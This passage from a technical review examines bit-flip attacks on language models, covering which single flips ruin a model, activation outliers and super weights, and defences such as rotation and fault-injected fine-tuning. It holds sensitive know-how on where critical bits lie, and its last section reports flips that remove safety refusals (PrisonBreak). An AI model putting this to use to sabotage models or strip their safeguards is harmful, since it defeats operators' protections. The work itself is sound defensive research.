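An attacker may need even fewer flips. In three of the eight models, Liu and Chen verified single flips that were enough on their own and that progressive bit search had missed. *SBFA* reports a similar gap for an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, where progressive bit search needed three flips and a method that directly tests 100 candidate bits needed one. Flip counts from progressive bit search are therefore a loose upper limit on the number an attacker needs against a language model.

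Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, with random bit errors at a rate of 0.03 percent. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity passed 100.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Failed trials | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

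The first three models failed only once or twice each, so the differences between them mean little. Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times, while Llama-2-7B failed once with almost the same number of flips.

Liu and Chen traced some failures of OPT-125M to individual bits and reproduced the collapse by flipping a single bit. If every failure of Qwen2.5-7B also came from a single bit, its failure rate would imply about 115 such bits among the 52 billion exposed to errors. A random flip would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of hitting one of them.

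Average accuracy can hide rare failures. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in the 16-bit floating-point weights of three models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy across the models fell by at most 1.9 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on tasks that require a written solution or program. About one flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit, so these averages may combine many harmless flips with a few that ruin the output.

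### Extreme activations amplify the error

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, where each output is a sum of activations multiplied by weights. If a flip changes one weight by Δw, the output changes by

Δy = x × Δw

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. The activations at one position in a layer's input, taken over all tokens, form a channel.

In the layer of OPT-125M where Liu and Chen traced the failures, one channel's activation reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels typically stay between −0.2 and 0.2. If the scale factor is 0.01, flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by 1.28. This changes the output by 7.68 at an activation of 6, but by only 0.256 at an activation of 0.2. Flipping the third-lowest bit changes the weight by only 0.04, but at an activation of 6 this changes the output by 0.24, about as much as a top-bit flip can on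 an ordinary channel.

To offset an activation 30 times the usual size, training would have to make the change a bit flip causes in a weight 30 times smaller. When Rahaman and Bhunia limited the weight range of an image classifier, the average change from a top-bit flip shrank only by about half.

The formula covers one layer, and later layers can dampen or amplify the error. The three verified single-flip failures nevertheless fit it well:

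| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Largest activation in the channel | Channel's rank in its layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

The model with the largest outlier also had the highest perplexity after the flip. It had the highest failure rate of the four models in the random-error test, too. Three cases are not enough to determine how many failures have other causes.

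Researchers already knew of these outliers from work on quantization, where they noticed them because large models lost accuracy at 8 bits unless the format preserved a few very large values (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they occur mainly in a few fixed channels, on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Since every text has a first token, a flip that affects such a channel can do damage whatever the user writes.

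Outliers can be dangerous without being enormous. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition that counts an activation as "massive" if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Two of the three channels in the table stay well below 100.

### Weights that create the outliers

A flip can also damage a weight that helps create an outlier. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) study "super weights", individual weights whose removal ruins a model. Earlier work had traced extreme activations to these weights, which lie in the down-projection layers that shrink a long list of activations back to the model's usual width. Setting the known super weights to zero raised OLMo-1B's perplexity 3,663-fold and OLMo-7B's from 9.59 to 42,024.

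A bit flip can have almost the same effect as zeroing a weight. If a super weight is the largest of the weights that share an 8-bit scale factor, flipping its top bit nearly removes it, for example by turning a stored 127 into −1.

Large weights are not always critical, however. In five other models, zeroing the weights that ranked highest by magnitude had no measurable effect.

Retraining only the critical "super weights" doesn't look promising as a defence. When Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 super weights and froze everything else, OLMo-1B's accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64 percent. They were trying to improve accuracy, not resistance to bit flips, but the result suggests that a defence would have to spread the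 function of the super weights across a layer. Ordinary fine-tuning may not do this. When they applied LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, only to the attention layers, accuracy rose to about 67 percent but the super weights stayed unchanged.

### Two sign flips in a mixture-of-experts model

Galil and colleagues disabled a much larger model without using any data. They flipped the signs of the largest weights in the early layers. A sign flip changes a weight w to −w, so the largest weights change the most.

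One study mainly targeted Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Flipping the signs of two weights, in two different experts, reduced the model's accuracy on 50 mathematics problems from 78 percent to zero. The damaged model repeated the same sentence instead of solving the problems.

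The table shows how many sign flips this method needed to reduce three models' accuracy to zero. The last column gives their accuracy after random sign flips in the first five blocks of layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Chosen sign flips | Accuracy after random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 70% after 27 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 14 | 80% after 100 flips |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 32 | 92% after 100 flips |

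The test had only 50 problems, so the small declines in the last column are uncertain, but the collapse under chosen flips is clear. Choosing bits with gradients computed on random input sometimes did more damage. Four flips chosen this way cut Qwen3-4B to about 4 percent accuracy, and 17 cut Nemotron Nano to zero.

Dividing a model into experts doesn't contain the damage from a bit flip, because a flip in one expert can affect tokens that don't pass through it. In a related test, a single exponent flip damaged an expert that handled only 4.14 percent of the tokens, and none of the first several generated ones, but the output was gibberish from the start. The expert had processed part of the prompt, and the researchers suggest that attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, carried the corrupted values forward.

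These tests used floating-point weights, where flipping an exponent bit does even more damage than flipping a sign bit. Flipping one chosen exponent bit in the early layers reduced the accuracy of all three models to zero, and flipping one random exponent bit left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6 percent accuracy.

### Single flips across model families

*SBFA* covers seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It counts an attack as successful if accuracy falls below the level of guessing. One flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and task when the attacker could change only 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when the attacker could also change the tensors kept at 16 bits, such as normalization weights.

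Each flip left the weight within its layer's normal range, so a check for abnormally large weights would miss it, and resetting out-of-range weights while the model runs would not undo it.

Protecting the most vulnerable part of a model may not be enough. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many critical bits were in one early down-projection layer, but a search that excluded that layer still found 18 bits that could each ruin the model if flipped.

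The evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed. *SBFA* found no consistent relationship between model size and the number of critical bits. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models are more susceptible and describes a single flip that reduced accuracy from 73.5 percent to zero. But size does not reliably protect a model, since even the 14-billion-weight model in *SBFA* collapsed after one flip.

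The model family seems to matter more. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* compares Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers used five methods to pick 64 bits each per model, then flipped the bits one at a time. The most damaging method for Llama-2-7B found 61 bits that each raised perplexity above 1,000 when flipped. The same method found 48 such bits in Mistral-7B and none in Gemma-2-2B, although progressive bit search found three there. Each weight matrix had a single scale factor, whereas Liu and Chen used one for every output channel. The coarser scaling can make a flip change a weight by more, which may be one reason so many single flips were harmful.

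Gemma3-12B, a later model from the same family, was also the most resistant in *SBFA* when only its 8-bit weights were open to attack. The attack needed five flips on one task and seven on the other. The 2026 comparison suggests, without testing it, that Gemma-2-2B has different activation outliers. If something in these models' training reduced their outliers, it could be a starting point for a defence.

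Multiple-choice tests can understate severe damage. The undamaged Llama-2-7B had a multiple-choice accuracy of 47.1 percent, and guessing gives 25 percent, so losing all ability would be a relative drop of only 47 percent. Most of the 61 flips that raised its perplexity above 1,000 lowered its accuracy by less than half. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5 percent of science questions correctly after its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. A defence tested only on multiple-choice accuracy could therefore look more effective than it is.

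The flips also damaged models that add image input to one of these language models. All 64 bits found by the most damaging method for Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of three such models built on it, without a new search. The language weights in these models can differ from the originals, so adapting a public model to a new use doesn't necessarily remove its weak points.

### Differences from image classifiers

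Single-flip failures also occur in image classifiers. Galil and colleagues used the same gradient method to cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4 percent with one sign flip. They list identical figures for the 8-bit and floating-point versions, so it is unclear which one they attacked. In both kinds of model, flipping most bits does almost no harm, but a few bits are critical.

The effects of a bit flip last longer in a language model than in an image classifier. A classifier's error on one image doesn't affect the next, but a language model uses the damaged weight for every token and then takes its own faulty output as input. Huang and colleagues compared flips in weights with flips in activations, which corrupt only one pass through the model. When the flips struck while the model was processing the prompt, average accuracy on a programming test fell from 42.4 percent to 38.2 percent with a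 weight flip and to 40.2 percent with an activation flip. On multiple-choice tasks, where the first generated token decides the answer, the two kinds of flip did similar damage.

Random sign flips seem to do more harm in language models than in image classifiers. Galil and colleagues found that many image classifiers lost little accuracy even after 100,000 random sign flips, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 8 percentage points after 27. They suggest that small errors compound during text generation.

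However, language models can look sturdier than image classifiers when weights are 8-bit and random errors can occur in any bit. Liu and Chen's models survived most trials at a bit error rate of 0.03 percent, while Stutz and colleagues found that a rate of 0.001 percent raised the error of a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet by more than 7 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Liu and Chen's finer scale factors limit how much a flip can change a weight.

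The most damaging bit positions differ between image classifiers and language models too. Galil and colleagues found that in floating-point image classifiers, a few sign flips usually did more damage than the same number of exponent flips, though not in every network. In language models, exponent flips were clearly worse. Flips in the lowest bits do little damage in either. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), which simulates faults in individual processor instructions, also found that flips in the low-order bits were almost harmless and that the two highest bits were the most sensitive.

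### Rotation as a benchmark for training

Liu and Chen reduce the amplification without training. Their method, Rotated Robustness, mixes each layer's activations so that no channel carries an extreme value alone, and transforms the weights to match. If Q is a rotation matrix, or more generally any orthogonal matrix, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where X holds the activations and W the weights. The layer's output stays the same apart from rounding.

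For example, suppose two activations are 6 and 0 and their weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the output is 3. Mixing the pair changes the activations to 4.24 and 4.24 and the weights to 0.424 and 0.283. The output is still 3, but the largest activation has fallen by almost a third. In OPT-125M, the method spreads the extreme channel over 512 channels, so an activation of 6 contributes about 0.27 to each.

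With this defence, six of the eight models kept their perplexity below 100 throughout 100 chosen flips. OPT-125M exceeded 100 after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. Llama-2-7B was almost unaffected, with a perplexity of 5.31 after 100 flips. QuaRot, a more general rotation designed for quantization, kept five models below the threshold. None of the four models in the random-error test failed in 1,000 trials with either rotation.

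A control experiment supports the outlier explanation. Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned it to channels at random rather than giving the most to the extreme ones. With random assignment, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 chosen flips was about 181,000 instead of 5.31.

In four models timed on a recent graphics processor, the rotation slowed prompt processing by 5.2 to 14.1 percent and the generation of each token by 0.5 to 9.8 percent. It added less than 0.6 percent to storage. Robust training could avoid the delay, since it need not add computation when the model runs. Chen, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models against flips in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025), but they report results for BERT and GPT-2, which are not among these eight models.

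The benchmark's flip counts come from the same search that missed the single-flip failures in undefended models. Liu and Chen found that an attacker who knows the rotation would need 1,906 to 12,197 bit changes to recreate the three verified failures. But they did not search the rotated models for new weak points with a stronger method such as *SBFA*, so 100 flips may overstate the protection.

They also left scale factors, embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into activations) and normalization weights out of the test. Scale factors are a known target, and some of the critical bits in *SBFA* were in normalization weights. The rotation can't simply be extended to normalization weights, because normalization multiplies each channel by its own weight, and mixing the channels first would change the result. Training also can't protect some targets. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, flips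 in a model file's header or metadata, which the software uses to read the weights, reduced accuracy to zero.

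## Whether robust training carries over to language models

No published study appears to have measured how many chosen flips a large language model withstands after robust training. The direct tests use random errors, mostly on models with at most 3 billion weights, so one can only infer from how the methods developed on image classifiers work whether they would stop an attacker. A clear target for training is the result Liu and Chen got with rotation, which kept perplexity below 100 through 100 chosen flips in six of the eight models they rotated.

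### Fine-tuning with injected flips

The closest test is FlipGuard, the defence of Chen and colleagues, which combines fine-tuning on damaged weights with protection for the top exponent bit. Besides BERT, a small model that classifies text, and GPT-2, they tested OpenLlama-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with roughly 1 to 3 billion weights. Each fine-tuning step runs as follows:

1. The computer picks a fixed share of the weights at random and flips one random bit in each.
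2. It runs the same text through the clean model and the damaged one.
3. It adds a penalty for the difference between their outputs to the ordinary loss.
4. It updates the weights and clips any that would reach 2 in magnitude.

Training minimizes

L_task + λ × E ‖f(x; w̃) − f(x; w)‖₂

where w̃ are the damaged weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the clean model gives two classes scores of 2 and 0 and the damaged one gives 1.4 and 0.8, the differences are 0.6 and 0.8, and the penalty is 1 × λ. Random bit error training instead compares the damaged network's output with the correct answer. The paper is inconsistent about L_task, which its formula calculates on the clean model and its printed algorithm on the damaged one.

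Protecting the exponent needs almost no training. A floating-point weight below 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so the computer can force that bit to 0 before using the weight. Only 1,445 of GPT-2's 124 million weights exceeded 2 in magnitude, and clipping these to below 2 makes the forced 0 correct for every weight. In image classifiers, a limit of 0.1 made the model spread its computation over more weights, but a limit of 2 is far too loose to have this effect.

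The table gives results for the three larger models with flips in 1 percent of the weights. Chen and colleagues also tested the 2020 binarization and clustering defence, an image-classifier method. Such methods are rarely tested directly on language models.

| Model and test | No flips | Undefended | Binarization and clustering | FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama-3B, general knowledge | 47.61% | 33.19% | 35.12% | 39.34% |
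| OpenLlama-3B, perplexity | 22.89 | 55.94 | 49.82 | 40.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 63.87% | 47.26% | 50.91% | 55.63% |
| Gemma-2-2B, paraphrase detection | 88.68% | 69.38% | 68.15% | 73.88% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reading (F1 score) | 86.17% | 67.84% | 69.83% | 78.35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 44.41% | 32.35% | 36.81% | 38.84% |

FlipGuard improved results in all 18 combinations of model and test in the study. In the three larger models, it recovered between 23 and 57 percent of the performance lost to the flips. Binarization and clustering helped in 12 combinations and did worse than no defence in the other six. These results don't show whether binarization alone carries over, because the paper reports the two methods as one defence, and the original code page warns against combining them.

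Fine-tuning contributed less than the simple exponent protection. On GPT-2 with flips in 1 percent of the weights, fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on a sentiment test from 75.61 to 77.32 percent, exponent protection alone raised it to 78.34 percent, and the two together raised it to 80.58 percent. With flips in 10 percent of the weights, fine-tuning alone added 10 points. The full defence added 8 points on a knowledge test when the flips were in GPT-2's embeddings, but only 0.7 when they were in the feed-forward layers. Those layers include the down-projections, where *SBFA* found many of the critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

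The undefended scores are hard to reconcile with other work. If the weights are 32-bit, as in the paper's analysis, flips in 1 percent of GPT-2's weights would hit about 39,000 top exponent bits and make most of those weights extremely large. Single flips of this kind ruined many image classifiers, yet GPT-2 kept 75.61 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Forcing those bits back to 0 should then have restored nearly all the lost accuracy, but it added less than 3 points. The injected faults may have been milder than described, so the size of the gains is uncertain. How much the defence lowers ordinary accuracy is also unclear, because the results table gives scores without flips only for undefended models.

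Even a large gain in robustness to random flips would be little evidence of robustness to an attacker. Liu and Chen tested FaR, a defence that rewires vulnerable connections without training. It prevented every failure in 1,000 random-error trials on each of four models. But when attacked with progressive bit search, all eight models with FaR exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 46 flips.

### Training with faults from the start

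Chen and colleagues could not afford to retrain large models from scratch. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of smaller language models, with 8 to 930 million weights, on simulated faulty hardware. They aimed to save energy, and they studied dropped products rather than bit flips. When the simulated chip detects an arithmetic error, it drops the four products involved, in effect setting them to zero. At a fault rate of 1 percent, a sum of 4,000 products loses about ten blocks of four. Every sequence of text gets a new random set of faults.

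They measure the cost of faults by the share of a model that still does useful work. If a faulty model with N weights predicts text as well as a fault-free one with η weights, this share is η/N. A faulty model with 800 million weights that only matches a fault-free one with 400 million would have a share of 0.5. The fitted curve has the form

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where n is the logarithm of the model's size relative to 40 million weights, and the coefficients depend on the fault rate. (A further term for much larger models was too small to measure.) Because of the squared term, the useful share first falls as models grow and then rises again. Simple duplication would make it fall towards zero, so the researchers suggest that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code.

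This is the best evidence that next-token training can produce redundancy when faults are present. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly, and with enough faults, more training data could make them worse. The extrapolation to larger models is less secure because the fit fixed the extra curvature at zero for models trained without faults, although the researchers report seeing the same trend in the raw data. They estimate that a test at around 100 billion weights would take about 100 million GPU-hours.

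A model trained with faults also needed more text to reach the same quality, and the extra amount grew with the fault rate.

Dropping a product changes the sum much less than flipping the weight's top bit. With an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.05, losing the product changes the sum by 0.3, while a top-bit flip at a scale factor of 0.01 changes it by 7.68. The simulated faults were also not chosen to do harm, and they change from one sequence to the next, whereas a flipped bit damages every prediction until someone reloads the model.

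Work on analog chips covers larger models but has the same limits. The 2025 paper *Analog Foundation Models* trains Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B to perform about as well under analog noise as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, keep the original weights fixed and train only small added matrices, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Their method improved fine-tuning under noise for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. Analog noise disturbs many values slightly, and the results for sharpness-aware minimization showed that resistance to small disturbances can be a poor predictor of resistance to one very large error.

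### Clipping and next-token prediction

No published study has tested tight weight clipping, flatness penalties or training on chosen flips against bit flips in large language models, so any judgement about their effect there is an inference.

Clipping works on image classifiers because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of the correct class and the others widens, and a network with small weights can widen that gap only by using many of them. In text, a wider gap lowers the loss less consistently, because a sentence often has several plausible continuations while a photograph usually has one correct label. If "dog" comes next 60 percent of the time and "cat" 40 percent, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and a wider gap raises it. Label smoothing caps the gap in a similar way, and in the image experiments it removed most of the benefit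 of clipping at a limit of 0.15.

The size of the vocabulary, however, should help robust training carry over. To give one token a probability of 90 percent when 49,999 others share the rest equally, a model needs a logit gap of 13, compared with 4.4 for ten image classes. A clipped language model would still have to produce large gaps between plausible and implausible tokens, so some pressure towards redundancy should remain. At the tightest limits, clipping worked almost as well with label smoothing as without it, which also suggests that an unlimited reward for wider gaps isn't essential.

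Activation outliers are a more serious obstacle. Clipping limits each weight but not the sum of many weighted inputs. For example, a neuron with 10,000 inputs of 0.1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1, outputs 100. A clipped model could therefore still produce an extreme activation from many small weights. The outlier would no longer depend on a single weight, but it would still multiply the effect of a bit flip in the next layer.

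Binarization has the same weakness, and experiments on small models fit this explanation. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) injects random errors into versions of BERT with one-bit weights. In BinaryBERT, accuracy began to fall at bit error rates above 5 percent with 4-bit activations and above 2 percent with 8-bit activations. With 8-bit activations and a 10 percent error rate, accuracy was no better than chance. In BIT, a second model, a 10 percent error rate lowered accuracy by 12 points with 8-bit activations, 7 with 4-bit and 3.7 with one-bit. The paper attributes this to weight errors changing the result by more when activations have more bits. When all activations in a layer have the same magnitude, no channel can amplify a flip much more than another. But at bit error rates below 2 percent, BIT was most accurate with 8-bit activations, so limiting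 the activations reduces accuracy when there are few or no errors.

### Flatness penalties and outliers

A flatness penalty could discourage outlier activations, which a penalty on weight size can't do. In a linear layer, the curvature of the loss at a weight is proportional to the square of the activation that the weight multiplies. If one channel's activations are 30 times as large as the rest, its weights have about 900 times the curvature, other things being equal. In a layer with 4,096 channels, that channel's weights would make up 0.02 percent of the layer but contribute about 18 percent of its Hessian trace, so training that lowers the trace would tend to shrink the outlier.

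This only works if the outlier is present for most tokens, but many outliers occur mainly on the first token of a text. If the activation is 6 on one token in 1,000 and 0.2 on the others, its average square is only about twice the usual value, so the outlier would have little effect on the penalty. The flips that matter also cause far larger changes than the small ones that curvature describes.

The only transformer that Pranto and colleagues trained this way was the image classifier DeiT-tiny, so there is no direct evidence for language models. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) adapts sharpness-aware minimization to the fine-tuning of large models, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Both remove a practical obstacle, but neither was designed for bit flips.

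### Why the last layers are not enough

To save time on ImageNet, Pranto and colleagues penalized only the curvature of the last layer. They report that Hessian-aware training flattened the loss surface most in layers near the output, and that most of the reduction in dangerous weights was in the final classification layers. However, the figures for ResNet-50 show a similar reduction in its convolutional layers.

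Training only the last few layers is poorly suited to language models, because many of their fatal flips are in early layers. Galil and colleagues disabled three models by flipping one exponent bit in the first few blocks. Subramanian and colleagues looked for the weights that produce the largest activation spikes in OLMo-1B and found nine that did so in all 1,000 texts they tried. The nine were spread across layers 1 to 12 of 16, so training only the last few layers would leave them all unchanged. Later layers might learn to correct errors from earlier ones, but the classifiers that Aegis adds to image models for this purpose were least effective against damage near the input.

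Retraining only the super weights reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy on science questions to chance. Subramanian and colleagues found that also training the surrounding weights did not help, even when they trained 36,864 weights. In one such run, the training loss rose from 2 to 202. A low-rank update to each entire down-projection layer raised accuracy from about 61 to 68.7 percent. This update changes all the weights in the layer together, including the super weights. A defender could inject bit flips during this kind of fine-tuning, but these experiments measured accuracy, not robustness.

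### How often training would meet a fatal flip

Another problem with random injection in language models is that fatal bits are very rare. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4 percent of Liu and Chen's trials at a bit error rate of 0.03 percent. If training injected errors at that rate, only about one step in 30 would include damage that ruins the model, and for Llama-2-7B only about one in 1,000. The other steps would train the model on flips it mostly tolerates already.

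A higher flip rate would expose the model to fatal bits more often. At 1 percent, a training step on Qwen2.5-7B would hit about one fatal bit on average, assuming that single bits caused all the failures. It would also flip more than 500 million other bits, which might prevent learning, as injected errors did in some image classifiers. Choosing flips by gradient, or injecting them more often on channels with large activations, would expose the model to more of the harmful flips for the same overall disturbance. Neither approach seems to have been tried on a large language model.

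### What a second pass costs

Liu and Chen object that robust training needs extra optimization at the scale of large language models and may reduce their ordinary quality. *LM-Fix* (2025) instead detects damaging flips in a language model's weights and repairs them. Whether robust training takes too much computation depends mainly on how much text it uses.

By a common estimate, a forward and backward pass takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or about 29 hours on a graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Also running a damaged copy of the model adds another 29 hours, which most organizations that fine-tune such models can afford. Over 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same second pass would add about 58,000 GPU-hours.

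Searching for chosen flips takes more compute. The method of Stutz and colleagues calculates ten gradients per batch to find the flips and two more to update the weights, so the billion-token example would take about 350 hours instead of 29, which is slow but feasible. The search also needs a gradient for every stored weight, which takes much more memory than LoRA normally does. Penalizing the full Hessian trace would also take a lot of compute, since it made training on CIFAR-10 more than nine times slower.

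Low-rank fine-tuning can reduce the computation needed for the second pass. In FlipGuard, the clean and damaged models share most of their computation, and Chen and colleagues measured only 22 percent more training time on GPT-2 than with ordinary fine-tuning. They expect the computation for the extra loss to grow in proportion to model size.

### Training that suppresses outliers

If large activations cause most of the amplification, the most direct training defence would be to prevent them from forming. Researchers already train models this way so that they can be stored in very few bits. The defence is plausible, but there appear to be no published tests of it against bit flips.

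*Bit-by-Bit* (2026) combines splitting of the outlier channels with quantization-aware training, in which the model learns with its weights already rounded. In the usual form of splitting, two channels each carry half of the original value and keep the original weights, so the output doesn't change. An activation of 6 becomes two of 3, and a flip in one of the attached weights does half as much damage. Reducing the activation to an ordinary 0.2 would take 30 copies, so rotation has an advantage because it can spread a value over hundreds of channels with little extra storage.

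The method's low-bit weights might also help. A 2-bit ResNet-20 resisted targeted attacks about as well as a binarized one, probably because its nonzero weights all had the same magnitude. *Bit-by-Bit* reports a perplexity of 11.02 on WikiText-2 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 2-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Also reducing the activations to 2 bits, which would limit outliers much more strictly, lowered average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 56.91 to 51.52 percent.

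A very small experiment suggests that quantization-aware training can make weight changes less harmful. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) compares this training with rounding a finished model, using a two-block model only 32 channels wide that learns to look up one of eight tokens. Each weight had either two possible values (one bit) or three. After 16 changes to the stored weights, the models trained with rounding were damaged less in all 12 comparisons. Part of the difference may be because rounding a finished model so coarsely leaves it close to failure even before its weights are changed. The experiment also did not use changes chosen by an attacker, and a model this small may not have the outliers that make larger ones fragile.

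One could test the outlier explanation directly by training the same model with and without outlier suppression, storing both versions in 8 bits, and attacking each with progressive bit search and with the stronger single-flip search from *SBFA*. If the explanation is right, suppression should increase the number of flips needed to break the model roughly as much as rotation does, without the delay that rotation adds to every prediction.

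### Flips that remove refusals

Some attackers want a language model to keep working but stop refusing harmful requests. *PrisonBreak* (2024) found that models with weaker safety training stopped refusing after fewer bit flips.

Preserving refusals under bit flips is a different property from resisting accuracy loss. An attacker can ruin accuracy with any large enough damage, and outliers amplify the effect of a flip. To remove refusals, the attacker has to change one learned behaviour and leave the rest of the model intact, so the useful flips are probably milder. Stronger safety training may make refusals harder to remove, but there is no obvious reason it would limit the rise in perplexity under an untargeted attack. Conversely, a model could keep a perplexity of 5 through 100 untargeted flips and still lose its refusals to a few targeted ones. Robust fine-tuning might even weaken refusals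 if the data contain none, because fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can weaken safety training. A defender would therefore need to test both properties afterwards.
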